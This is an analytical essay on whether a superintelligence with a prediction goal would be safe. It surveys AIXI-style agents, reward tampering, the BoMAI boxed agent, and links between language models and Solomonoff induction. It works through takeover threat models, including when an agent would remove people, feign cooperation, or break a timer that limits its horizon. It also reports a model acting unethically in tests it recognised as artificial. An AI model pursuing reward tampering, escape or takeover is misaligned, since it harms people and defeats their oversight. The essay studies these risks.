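A goal of predicting one's own percepts would still apply however much the agent's theory of physics changed, but it might not if the agent's camera were replaced. If the new camera increased each percept from 1 bit to 20, predicting a whole percept correctly would be far harder, so an agent that counts correct predictions would prefer to keep the old camera. Its designers could score each bit separately, but then the agent could earn more points with a camera that produces more bits, including points for bits that never change. De Blanc leaves the problem of replaced sensors to others.

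### Which process is the predictor?

The goal of predicting correctly refers to the agent itself, since the predictions have to be its own. It is not obvious what this means once the agent can rewrite its program.

According to a result of Hibbard's, the agent would at least not abandon the goal on purpose. He considers an agent that chooses its next program along with its next action, and changes its program only for a definite improvement. If a program with a different goal led to better results by the agent's current utility function, the current program would already choose the actions that produce those results. The agent therefore gains nothing by switching and keeps its goal. The proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.

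Tegmark is less confident that a goal would last. He points out that people evolved to pass on their genes, yet people who understand this use contraceptives, and an AI that understood itself might find its own goal equally banal. But as he also says, evolution gave people a set of desires that used to lead to reproduction, rather than the goal of reproducing, and people can satisfy those desires while using contraception. An agent whose program contains the goal itself would have no such substitute desires to satisfy. Hibbard's result therefore counts against Tegmark's worry for AIXI-like agents, but not for a machine that acquired only a rough substitute for the intended goal.

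Keeping the goal does not settle whose predictions count. Orseau and Ring took up self-modification in a companion paper to their work on delusion, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). There the agent's program can change, but the hardware that runs it cannot. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed this last piece of separate machinery, so that the environment itself carries out the agent's computations. The value of what has happened so far becomes

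$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

where $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's block of memory at step t, ρ gives the probabilities of what the environment will do to it, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of that step. The equation has no actions and no percepts. It also has no maximum, because everything after the start follows from the environment's own rules. The only choice belongs to the programmers, who pick the first program $\pi_1$ from all those up to a certain length.

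Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square of cells with a particular pattern inside it, its "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is one that will learn to avoid them, and it can do this without containing any representation of the utility function.

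After the first step, the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may blur or disappear, and the heart may drift away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring say that $\pi_t$ is then better understood as a window onto whichever part of the environment the utility function depends on. They ask which part of the whole computation is the agent, but don't answer the question.

A prediction goal must specify which predictions count, because this changes what the agent should do. Suppose a forecasting machine has 1,000 forecasts left to make and will get 80 per cent of them right. It could also run as ten exact copies, all making the same forecasts, or erase itself after building a program elsewhere that is right 95 per cent of the time. The expected numbers of correct predictions are as follows.

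| What counts as the predictor | Stay the same | Run ten copies | Build a better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original block of memory | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Anything running the original program | 800 | 8,000 | 0 |
| The original program and whatever it builds | 800 | 8,000 | 950 |

Under the first two definitions, the machine won't replace itself with something better, so it would be a poor candidate for a superintelligence that keeps improving. Under the third, it can improve, but it would score far higher by copying itself. Scoring the average copy instead of the total would remove this incentive, but the machine could then raise its average by shutting down the copies with the hardest forecasts. These questions don't arise for AIXI, because its equation has only one history, with one place in it for the agent's predictions.

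### What is a stopped history worth?

If an embedded predictor can be copied, it can also come to an end, and its designers have to put a value on that. AIXI has such a value built in. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, turn the interpretation of missing probability as a chance of death into a definition. The chance of dying at a given step is

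$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha)$$

An agent that maximises reward provably treats death, meaning the end of its percepts, exactly like a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever. Shifting all rewards below zero can therefore make the agent seek death.

This matters for a prediction goal because there are two natural ways to score predictions. Suppose a predictor faces ten tosses of a fair coin. If it earns 1 point for each correct guess, it expects 5 points from continuing and 0 from ending its history at once, so it continues. If it instead tries to minimise log loss, it expects a score of −10 bits from continuing and 0 from ending at once, so it would rather stop. Adding 2 bits to the score at each step would make it prefer to continue.

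Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use the effect as a safeguard. A death-seeking agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They add that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

AIXI also tends to misjudge the risk. Suppose its environment has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, and AIXI initially gives this hypothesis the same weight as an otherwise identical one in which the environment never ends. Each step it survives lowers the odds of the risky hypothesis by 1 per cent. After 500 steps, AIXI is more than 99 per cent sure that it is safe, but its true chance of surviving another 500 is still below 1 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on its actual path goes to zero whatever the true risk is. AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, if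 it has always stayed away from a cliff, it has no evidence from its survival about what would happen if it jumped.

All this takes the missing probability to be a chance of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no strong argument that it is one, and considers the alternative that the agent's hypotheses simply fail to say what comes next. Its example has two actions. The first always brings a reward of 1. The second brings a reward of 2, but half the time the history ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t count with a weight of $2^{-t}$. An agent that always takes the safe action gets 1 in total. One that always takes the risky action gets

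$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\tfrac23$$

so the safe action is better.

If the missing probability means ignorance, a cautious agent can assume the worst possible continuation. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst case after a break is a reward of 1 at every remaining step. This adds another 2/3 to the value of the risky policy, making it the better one. A third option is to rescale the probabilities so that none is missing, in which case the risky policy earns a reward of 2 at every step.

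| Meaning of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth nothing | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Nothing, after rescaling | 1 | 2 |

For a predictor that maximises its number of correct guesses, the first two interpretations agree, because the worst continuation is a run of wrong guesses, which scores zero, as death does. For a predictor that minimises log loss, one interpretation makes death the best possible outcome, since it ends all further losses, while the other makes it as bad as a series of confident mistakes. Neither the data nor the phrase "predict as well as possible" determines which interpretation the designers should use.

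### Can particles define prediction?

Tegmark thought predictive ability could probably be defined rigorously in terms of particle arrangements. We can test this in the Game of Life, where the physics is fully known. Orseau and Ring mention the goal of maximising the number of live cells in the whole grid. This is the kind of goal Tegmark has in mind, and anyone can check it by counting.

A definition of prediction has to cover more than one arrangement of the grid, because it must compare a forecast with a later event. We could mark one patch of ten cells as the forecast and another as the event, and award a point whenever the first patch matches what the second will look like 100 steps later. This definition is rigorous, but it gives an empty grid the highest possible score, because an empty grid stays empty and its two blank patches always match.

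To exclude the empty grid, we would have to require that the first patch would also have matched the second if the second had turned out differently. We would then have to specify a range of other possible grids and how much each one counts, which is the same choice of weights that any measure of predictive ability requires. We would also have to say which cells hold the forecast after the predictor has moved, grown or copied itself, and what score it gets once it is gone. Tegmark's claim is correct in the sense that we can write down many exact definitions, but nothing in physics makes one of them the right one, and each rewards different behaviour.

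Tegmark also makes the stronger claim that, of the goals we can currently program, only those expressed purely in physical quantities are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. De Blanc's example of temperature is a counterexample, because the programmers defined that goal in terms of atoms and a better theory of physics no longer included atoms. Tegmark acknowledges that we don't fully know the laws of physics. A goal defined in terms of particles is therefore guaranteed to stay well defined only if the AI never finds a better description of the world than particles, which is a strange thing to assume of a superintelligence.

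Defining a goal also doesn't guarantee that there is a best way to pursue it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes an agent that can claim a reward once, at any step t, and receives 1 − 1/t. The agent should claim the reward eventually, but waiting one more step always increases it, so no policy is optimal. A predictor that had to maximise its ability at the moment it stopped improving could have the same problem. Tegmark raised a related objection, that a final goal seems to need an end of time. Scoring every step and giving later steps less weight avoids the problem, but somebody has to choose the weights.

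Defining the goal by the agent's percepts protects it from new physics, but the goal is then no longer about particle arrangements, and the agent can change its sensors. Predictive ability is also a less stable goal than the other quantities on Tegmark's list, because "the ability of the AI to predict the future" refers to the AI itself, and a superintelligence keeps changing as it improves itself. The amount of entropy in the universe, for example, doesn't depend on which machine is trying to increase it.

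## Would a superintelligence with such a goal leave room for people?

Tegmark concludes that a superintelligence with a rigorously defined goal could pursue it better by eliminating us. He reasons that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics. Some arrangement of matter without us probably contains more of whatever physical quantity the agent maximises.

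This suggests a better arrangement exists, but the agent must also be able to bring it about, and the gain must be worth the risk. Tegmark doesn't go through these steps for any goal on his list, but we can reconstruct them for prediction.

### What a predictor gains from power

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

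An agent whose goal is to predict correctly could use more computing power to consider more programs. As with AIXI*tl*, each extra bit of program length would double the computation, so the agent could always use more computing power. More sensors would help it forecast a fixed set of events, just as more weather stations help people forecast rain.

The agent could also make the events themselves easier to forecast. Suppose it forecasts 1,000 events a day. People influence 200 of them, and it gets 70 per cent of those right, compared with 99 per cent of the rest. That makes 932 correct forecasts a day. If people no longer influenced anything, it might get 990 right.

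A superintelligence with this goal also has to protect whatever determines its score. People can switch it off, change its program or give it harder things to predict. Bostrom points out that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources.

Removing people would still be risky for the agent. Suppose people would leave it alone unless it tried to remove them, and would destroy it if it tried and failed. If q is the probability of failure, trying gives an expected 990 × (1 − q) correct forecasts a day, so the agent should try only if q is below about 5.9 per cent. It would accept a higher risk if it expected people to switch it off anyway. Bostrom warns that an agent might cooperate with people while cooperating serves its goal, then act against them once it expects to do better without them.

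An information-seeking agent would have a reason to keep people while it could still learn from them. But it would have no reason to treat them well, and it would replace them if it could learn more by using the same resources differently.

### Taking control of the reward

An agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes may have a further reason to seek power. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that such an agent cannot tell from any observation whether a reward means that people like the state of the world or that they like the reward being sent. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

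He imagines a magic box whose screen always shows how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the screen, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The argument that the agent will take control of what the camera sees needs six assumptions:

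1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it knows what information is worth.
3. It doesn't start out overwhelmingly confident that the box is the source.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat weaker opponents in any contest it is possible to win.

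Cohen supports the first assumption with an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it must quickly work out what earns points in each game. He thinks ordinary progress in AI will probably produce agents that satisfy the second assumption, but he doesn't take it for granted, because he has designed an agent that violates it.

The next two assumptions determine whether a test is worthwhile. Suppose the agent gets 0.6 per step by doing what we want, and would get 1 per step by controlling the camera's view if the camera hypothesis is true. It gives this hypothesis a probability p and has N steps left. If a test costs at most one step's reward, it pays when

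$$0.4\,pN>0.6$$

If p is 1 in 100, the agent needs more than 150 steps. If the camera hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, p is about 1 in a million and the agent needs about 1.6 million steps.

The third assumption fails for a chess program, because the hypothesis "I get a reward for winning" is much simpler than one that describes the Earth, a computer and the program that checks who won. But an agent that works in the wider world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

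The interviewers suggest showing the agent false numbers during training and telling it that these don't count. Cohen answers that the agent could adjust its hypothesis to be that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button that means "this doesn't count". This makes the camera hypothesis slightly more complex, and he would like researchers to find out whether enough changes of this kind could make the agent ignore that hypothesis.

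An easy test is to hold a card with a number on it in front of the camera. The reward then matches the card, which rules out the hypothesis that the number on the box determines the reward. The agent then does best by keeping a 1 in front of the camera and preventing anyone from interfering. People would try to stop it, and whether they succeed depends on the last two assumptions.

The agent would outcompete us for energy and leave none for growing food, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. Cohen and his co-authors wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Cohen doubts that other advanced agents could guard against it, because they would accept an offer of the highest reward forever in return for not interfering.

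### Which assumptions apply to prediction

People could give an agent a prediction goal by rewarding its correct forecasts or, as Ring and Orseau did, by writing the goal into its utility function.

| Assumption | Goal taught through rewards | Goal written into the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Good hypotheses about the source of reward | needed | not needed |
| Rational planning | needed | needed |
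| No overwhelming confidence in the intended source | needed | not needed |
| Cheap tests | needed | only to learn how to control its percepts |
| Control is possible | needed | needed |
| Beats weaker opponents | needed | needed |

The argument needs fewer assumptions for a prediction-seeking agent than for one that learns from rewards. An agent that learns from rewards has to find out whether they depend on the weather or on what the gauge reports, whereas a prediction-seeking agent's utility function already refers to its percepts.

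The two goals would also lead to different behavior if the agent never tampered. In Cohen's example, an agent convinced that its reward comes from the box would try to improve the world, because the box by definition shows how good the world is, though it might still seek power to do so. A predictor convinced that its goal is to forecast the real weather would leave the gauge alone, but it would still benefit from making the weather simpler and stopping people from affecting it. Preventing tampering would therefore not make a prediction goal safe.

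### Could it be content in a delusion box?

A prediction-seeking agent that writes its own percepts might still want more than a computer and some electricity. Bostrom rejects a similar suggestion, that a superintelligence without rivals would want only enough resources to run its mind and a virtual reality. He argues that it could use more resources for backups and defences, and that acquiring them would eventually take very little effort, since one successful self-replicating probe could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe.

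An agent that already predicts perfectly can still gain a lot from better defences. If it has a one in a million chance of being destroyed each year, it can expect about a million years of correct predictions. Reducing that chance to one in ten million gives it about ten million years. Cohen likewise expects an agent that controls its reward to want a defence against comets, since nothing in its goal gives it a reason to save energy.

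Bostrom also describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there are 32, and acquire more resources to do so. An agent in a delusion box could keep checking its box in the same way.

However, Bostrom says that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has equally powerful rivals or lacks the technology to expand using few resources. An agent may not even need to stay intelligent. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its own brain. Similarly, a predictor that shows itself only a blue sky needs hardly any intelligence to forecast the next percept.

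But the larva can settle down only because its rock is safe enough. If a company's superintelligence did nothing but look at a blue sky, the company would probably switch it off. Cohen argues that an agent that set its own reward to the maximum in its computer's memory would predict that people would shut it down the next day, so it would also have to prevent that. An agent that needs to be left alone for a long time, such as the survival agent, is therefore harmless only while it can't defeat the people who might disturb it, or doesn't have to.

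### Would a short horizon remove the motive?

Taking control usually costs something at first, so an agent that cares only about the near future may not bother. Suppose an agent predicts 90 per cent of its percepts correctly. Taking control would reduce this to 50 per cent for 1,000 steps, after which it would get every prediction right. With a horizon of T steps, taking control is better only if

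$$500+(T-1000)>0.9\,T$$

which means T must be greater than 5,000. An agent with a horizon of 100 steps has no reason to start.

Cohen agrees that an agent with a sufficiently short horizon shouldn't try to take over, because experiments would use up a larger share of the time it cares about and a takeover would have to succeed very quickly. He finds it hard to imagine a takeover by an agent that maximises only the next hour's reward. But if a timer ends the hour, the agent could extend the hour by breaking the timer. A safe limit therefore depends on how quickly the agent could break the timer, which may be much faster than taking over the world.

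Giving later rewards less weight may not be enough to stop an agent from expanding. Bostrom agrees that this can discourage investment if the weights fall fast enough. But he points out that it shrinks the downsides of sending out a probe in the far future as much as the benefits, when both are valued today. An agent that finds expansion worthwhile now may therefore plan to continue it indefinitely.

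A cautious agent could lack the motive to take over the world even with a long horizon. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by its worst result under any hypothesis it considers plausible. If it considers enough hypotheses, at least one will predict a bad result for a plan as new as a takeover, so the agent will prefer familiar plans.

### Do trained systems want their reward?

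In 2022, the researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of trained systems, because training uses rewards to select behaviour, which need not make the resulting system want rewards. The interviewers in Hear This Idea compare this to dog breeding. If a breeder always picks the dog that does best at a task, the breed improves without any dog learning that there is a competition. They also mention evolution, which selects for reproduction but, in Tegmark's example, produced people who use contraception.

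Cohen replies that a versatile agent has to learn what its task is as it goes along. In an unfamiliar video game, it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. This raises the problem of the box and the camera, whether or not we call the score a reward. He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

He doesn't think evolution is a good guide to what training will produce. Evolution is slow and can test an inherited tendency only in real lives, so it has had little time to adapt people to contraception and sperm banks. A training method with a model of the world could test an agent in imagined situations and correct the agent before those situations occur.

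This is a good reason to expect better training to produce agents that pursue reward more consistently, but it doesn't show what they will want. An agent can use the score as evidence about its task and still care about the task. Cohen grants that a system could "just want to win at chess", but he describes such a system as having an enormous bias towards one hypothesis about reward. The disagreement is therefore largely about the third assumption, and whether training can create such a bias in an agent with wide abilities.

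Turner's argument doesn't affect AIXI, whose equation maximises reward by definition. It does matter for Tegmark's proposal if people try to carry that out by training. Training a system to predict well might not give it the intended goal of making correct predictions.

### A boxed agent with a short horizon

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) looks for designs in which an agent gains nothing by tampering. It uses causal influence diagrams, which show how some parts of a situation can affect others. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses such a diagram to design an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

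BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by displaying text, and the operator replies with text and a reward from 0 to 1. It runs in episodes with a fixed number of steps and tries to maximise only the reward of the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all remaining steps bring a reward of 0. Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until its rewards for the episode are final, so gaining power outside the room can't increase them.

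The room is designed as a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between them. If the pressure in either near-vacuum rises, explosives destroy the whole structure and kill the operator. Cohen and his co-authors think that a country or a large company could afford to build it.

The room alone isn't enough, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise. It might conclude that its reward is whatever the computer's memory ends up containing. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the past as well as the correct one does. BoMAI could then try to trick the operator into starting a process that would change the memory after the episode. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

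They therefore change the prior. If a hypothesis needs ℓ cells of memory to work out what happens during an episode, its weight is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}$$

where β is between 0 and 1. Memory used between episodes is free. A hypothesis can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, whereas one in which outside events affect the current rewards has to keep track of them. With β at 1/2, needing 20 more cells reduces a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million.

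Like Mentee, BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor choose its actions, but for a whole episode at a time. It has similar guarantees. Its reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and it defers to the mentor less and less. Its predictions also approach the truth, both when it acts and when the mentor does.

Cohen and his co-authors call a hypothesis benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on any effects BoMAI has on the outside world during the same episode. Their safety result is that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans with only benign hypotheses, and does so forever after, approaches 1.

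All these results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among BoMAI's hypotheses and that its starting uncertainty is finite. The safety result also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that any non-benign hypothesis that is accurate enough needs more memory than the true one.

Including the true environment is the hardest assumption to meet in practice, because BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, which no real computer could do. The memory assumption is the hardest to check. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and his co-authors compared successful neural networks for simulated tasks and found that larger environments tended to need larger networks, though the pattern is loose. One network for a three-dimensional environment had a width of 8, while one for a two-dimensional environment had a width of 20. Two environments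 with 24 dimensions needed widths of 400 and 1,600.

The safety result also doesn't cover BoMAI's early behavior. In a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen writes that he suspects BoMAI would never be ambitious, but that he has shown this only asymptotically. The paper's informal argument is that BoMAI would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

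Even a benign BoMAI would try to give convincing answers, which might not be correct. It might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and his co-authors think such a threat would hardly be credible, because the operator could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving the room.

The reasoning behind the box should also apply to an agent that maximises its correct predictions within an episode. Such an agent might get the operator to type the same thing every time, but it would gain nothing from power outside the room. It would be hard to make useful, because it has to receive its score before the door opens. People could therefore score its forecasts only on outcomes already recorded inside the room, not on next year's weather.

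## Is a system that is only trained to predict safer?

A system that is only trained to predict is safer in one respect. A prediction-seeking agent chooses actions that make its percepts easier to forecast, but this system has no actions to choose. Its designers adjust it until its forecasts fit recorded data, and those adjustments can't change the data. However, training doesn't determine how people later use the forecasts, and it leaves some doubt about how the system behaves in rare situations.

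In the example with two buttons, the prediction-seeking agent avoids the button that brings 20 random bits. A predictor trained on recordings of the screen with those bits has an average loss of at least 20 bits per recording. It can't switch to an easier screen, so it can lower its loss only by assigning better probabilities.

### Next-token training and Solomonoff induction

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, engineers show it existing text and adjust its parameters θ to reduce its log loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, analyse this process, in which the quantity to minimise is

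$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\mathbf E_{\nu}\bigl[-\log_2\rho_\theta(x_1\ldots x_n)\bigr]$$

where ν is a source of sequences, w(ν) is the share of the training data that comes from it, and $\rho_\theta(x_1\ldots x_n)$ is the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence of n tokens. As with any score based on log loss, the best forecaster is the mixture of all the sources, weighted by w. Solomonoff induction is such a mixture, with programs as the sources.

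Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time, and half from one that lands heads a quarter of the time. Among sequences that start with heads, the next toss is heads in 62.5 per cent of cases, so the best forecast after one head is 0.625. After two heads it is 0.70. Bayes's rule gives the same numbers. A network that reaches the lowest possible loss therefore infers which coin produced the sequence from the tosses so far, even though its parameters no longer change.

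*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein et al., 2024) describes training neural networks on the output of random programs, each run on a universal machine and stopped after a set number of steps. With more data and looser limits on the programs, the best predictor for such output approaches a normalised version of Solomonoff induction. A network learns that predictor only if it can represent it and training finds it, assumptions that Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic. In their experiments, larger networks predicted better, and the largest matched the optimal predictor on one simpler family of sources.

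In their 2026 report on superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues extend the comparison to ordinary pretraining. They suggest that we can view pretraining as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression, and that the approximation improves with scale. They call their arguments for the potential of current methods "neither complete nor conclusive".

There is evidence that large language models match Bayesian forecasters only imperfectly. A Bayesian forecaster can't expect its forecast to rise or fall on average. In the coin example, the forecast after one head is 0.625. It will rise to 0.70 if the next toss is heads and fall to 0.50 if it is tails, and the probability-weighted average of these is again 0.625. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reports that Falck and colleagues tested large language models for this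 property and found systematic violations. The review attributes them to the gap between finite networks and the theoretical optimum.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the comparison between language models and Solomonoff induction altogether. All three are affiliated with the company Oxford Immune Algorithmics and argue that AI needs methods that build and test explicit programs or theories. They asked 26 versions of language models to predict streams of digits, and compared them with a code that ignores complexity. A mixture that gives this code a tenth of its weight can lose at most 3.32 bits more than the code does. After 24 symbols, every model had exceeded this limit. The best had lost 4.5 bits more than the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

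Over 256 symbols, the extra loss of the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, while that of others kept growing. A mixture's extra loss would level off in this range if it gave the code a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,192, which is plausible for a network that learned mostly from prose. So the test is better evidence against the models whose extra loss kept growing than against the best three. It also can't refute the claim that these models approximate Solomonoff induction in some sense, because every computable forecaster does so on some reference machine, as Sterkenburg pointed out.

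The comparison between neural networks and Solomonoff induction concerns the probabilities that a network assigns. Solomonoff induction has no goals, so resembling it can't give a network goals. Genewein and colleagues note that the AIXI recipe would produce a general agent by adding planning and decision-making to the predictor. They leave open how far models already plan and make decisions internally after further training with rewards.

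### What a good average can hide

Networks only come close to the lowest possible loss, and Li and Teng examine which errors the remaining gap allows. Suppose the ideal mixture gives a certain opening a probability of one in a million. Another forecaster copies the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it gives each of two symbols a probability of one half for the next 10,000 steps. On average, its loss is at most 0.01 bits per sequence higher than the mixture's. But in a world that always starts with this opening and then follows a fixed rule, the forecaster makes 10,000 useless predictions.

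More generally, if a forecaster's average loss exceeds the ideal mixture's by η bits, its total squared error in a world of weight w can exceed the mixture's by order η/w. Li and Teng prove that this bound is tight for infinitely many computable worlds. The weighted average of the extra error over all worlds is only of order η.

A low average loss is limited evidence that a predictor is safe, because rare errors barely change it. Suppose a network gives one badly wrong forecast after a phrase found in one training sequence in a million. If that forecast adds 10 bits to the loss on the sequence, the average loss per sequence rises by 0.00001 bits, which nobody would notice. This doesn't make such behaviour likely, because training doesn't particularly favour it, but engineers have to look for it by means other than the average loss.

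Engineers can also train more on the rare cases that matter. If a kind of task makes up one in a million training sequences and they raise its share to one in a thousand, the largest possible error on it for a given η falls by a factor of a thousand.

### How a forecast becomes an action

A language model's probabilities have no effect until someone uses them. Usually, a program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. If the resulting text is a command, the program can run it and add the result to the text. The system then has actions, percepts and a history. Its policy is the model's prediction of what the character in the text would do next.

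Accurate predictions of what a person would do can cause harm when a program acts on them. Suppose a network correctly estimates that at each step a human engineer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the wrong file. If a program acts on samples from this forecast for 1,000 steps, it has a 63 per cent chance of deleting a wrong file at least once. Such a program can also carry out someone else's plan, even if the system has no goals of its own, because text about people with plans continues with the next step of the plan.

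A program can also use a predictor to forecast the results of several actions, then choose the one with the best forecast. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies this arrangement. Training doesn't constrain forecasts for actions that never occur in the data, so even a predictor with the lowest possible loss may be wrong about them. Because the program picks the action with the highest predicted return, it tends to choose actions whose value the predictor overestimates.

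For example, a familiar action might be worth 0.6, and the predictor estimates its value correctly. Nine untried actions are each worth 0.3, but the predictor's estimates for them are off by up to 0.4 in either direction. If any of those nine estimates is above 0.6, the planner takes an untried action and gets 0.3.

Suwandi limits the error in a policy's predicted value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by

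$$\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

where δ is the chance that the policy leads to a situation more than c times as common under it as in training. With η at 0.01 bits and c at 10, the second term is 0.19. If the policy also has a 20 per cent chance of reaching poorly covered situations, the error could be as large as 0.39. The result holds for policies chosen with the predictor's help, but it does not ensure that such policies keep δ small.

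### Do language models try to minimise prediction error?

Some researchers argued in 2026 that language models already act to reduce their prediction errors. On this view, a model infers which world best fits its text, and its output continues that world. They define an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it, such as "I will pick up that glass", and a goal as an expected outcome that depends on the predictor's actions. The idea resembles active inference, but its supporters have not yet worked it out fully in mathematical terms.

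Their main evidence comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a safety test as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It was more likely to behave unethically when it thought the test was a puzzle or simulation than when it suspected a trap. They argue that a system with fixed preferences would prefer the same outcome in each case. They also cite *The Artificial Self*, which found that changing a model's assigned identity affected its harmful behaviour about as much as changing its assigned goal.

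Both findings suggest that a model's behaviour depends heavily on how it interprets its situation, but they don't show that it is trying to predict well. An agent that wanted to do what its testers expected would also treat a puzzle and a trap differently. Models like Gemini were trained with rewards as well as pretrained, so prediction error is not the only thing that shaped them.

The view also has trouble explaining how a model writes random digits. When asked for 20 of them, a model that samples from its forecasts writes digits that it could not have predicted, whereas an agent that wanted to minimise its prediction errors would write 20 zeros. Supporters could answer that zeros would not fit the request, but then the request determines what the model should do, and minimising error adds little to the explanation. Sun and Firestone raised a similar objection to explaining human behaviour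 by people's predictions about themselves.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A forecaster with no goals can still affect the world if people act on its forecasts. Suppose a bank's customers read a forecast of the probability of a run on their bank. If the forecast probability is below 0.5, they stay calm and a run happens with probability 0.05. Otherwise they panic and a run happens with probability 0.95.

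| Announced probability | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 both become correct once announced, and they are equally accurate, even when measured by log loss. A forecaster whose only goal is accuracy therefore has no reason to choose the one that saves the bank.

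*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two standards for such cases. A forecast is performatively stable if it best fits the data that result from announcing it. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data that result from announcing it. At the bank, 0.05 and 0.95 meet both standards. If engineers keep retraining a forecaster on the results of its own announcements, it will settle on 0.05 if it starts below 0.5 and on 0.95 if it starts at 0.5 or above.

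The standards come apart when the effect is gradual. Suppose that announcing p leads to a run with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecaster that starts at 0 and is always adjusted to the latest results will announce 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.4. But the expected squared error of announcing p is

$$(0.2+0.5p)(1-p)^2+(0.8-0.5p)\,p^2=0.2+0.1p$$

which is lowest at p = 0. An agent that wanted the best score would announce that a run was impossible, knowing that its real chance was 0.2.

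This false announcement happens to protect the bank. If the chance were 0.3 + 0.5p, the error would be 0.3 − 0.1p, and the agent would announce that a run was certain. The chance of a run would then be 0.8, compared with 0.6 at the stable forecast.

*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is general. A scoring rule is proper if honest probabilities get the best expected score when forecasts don't influence the outcome. Squared error and log loss are both proper, but when forecasts do influence the outcome, the best-scoring report usually differs from what the forecaster believes. For questions with two possible outcomes and limited influence, a suitable rule can bring the best report as close as we like to a self-consistent one. No rule does this in general for three or more outcomes. Even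 honest forecasting would not protect the bank, because a forecast of 0.95 would be as honest as one of 0.05.

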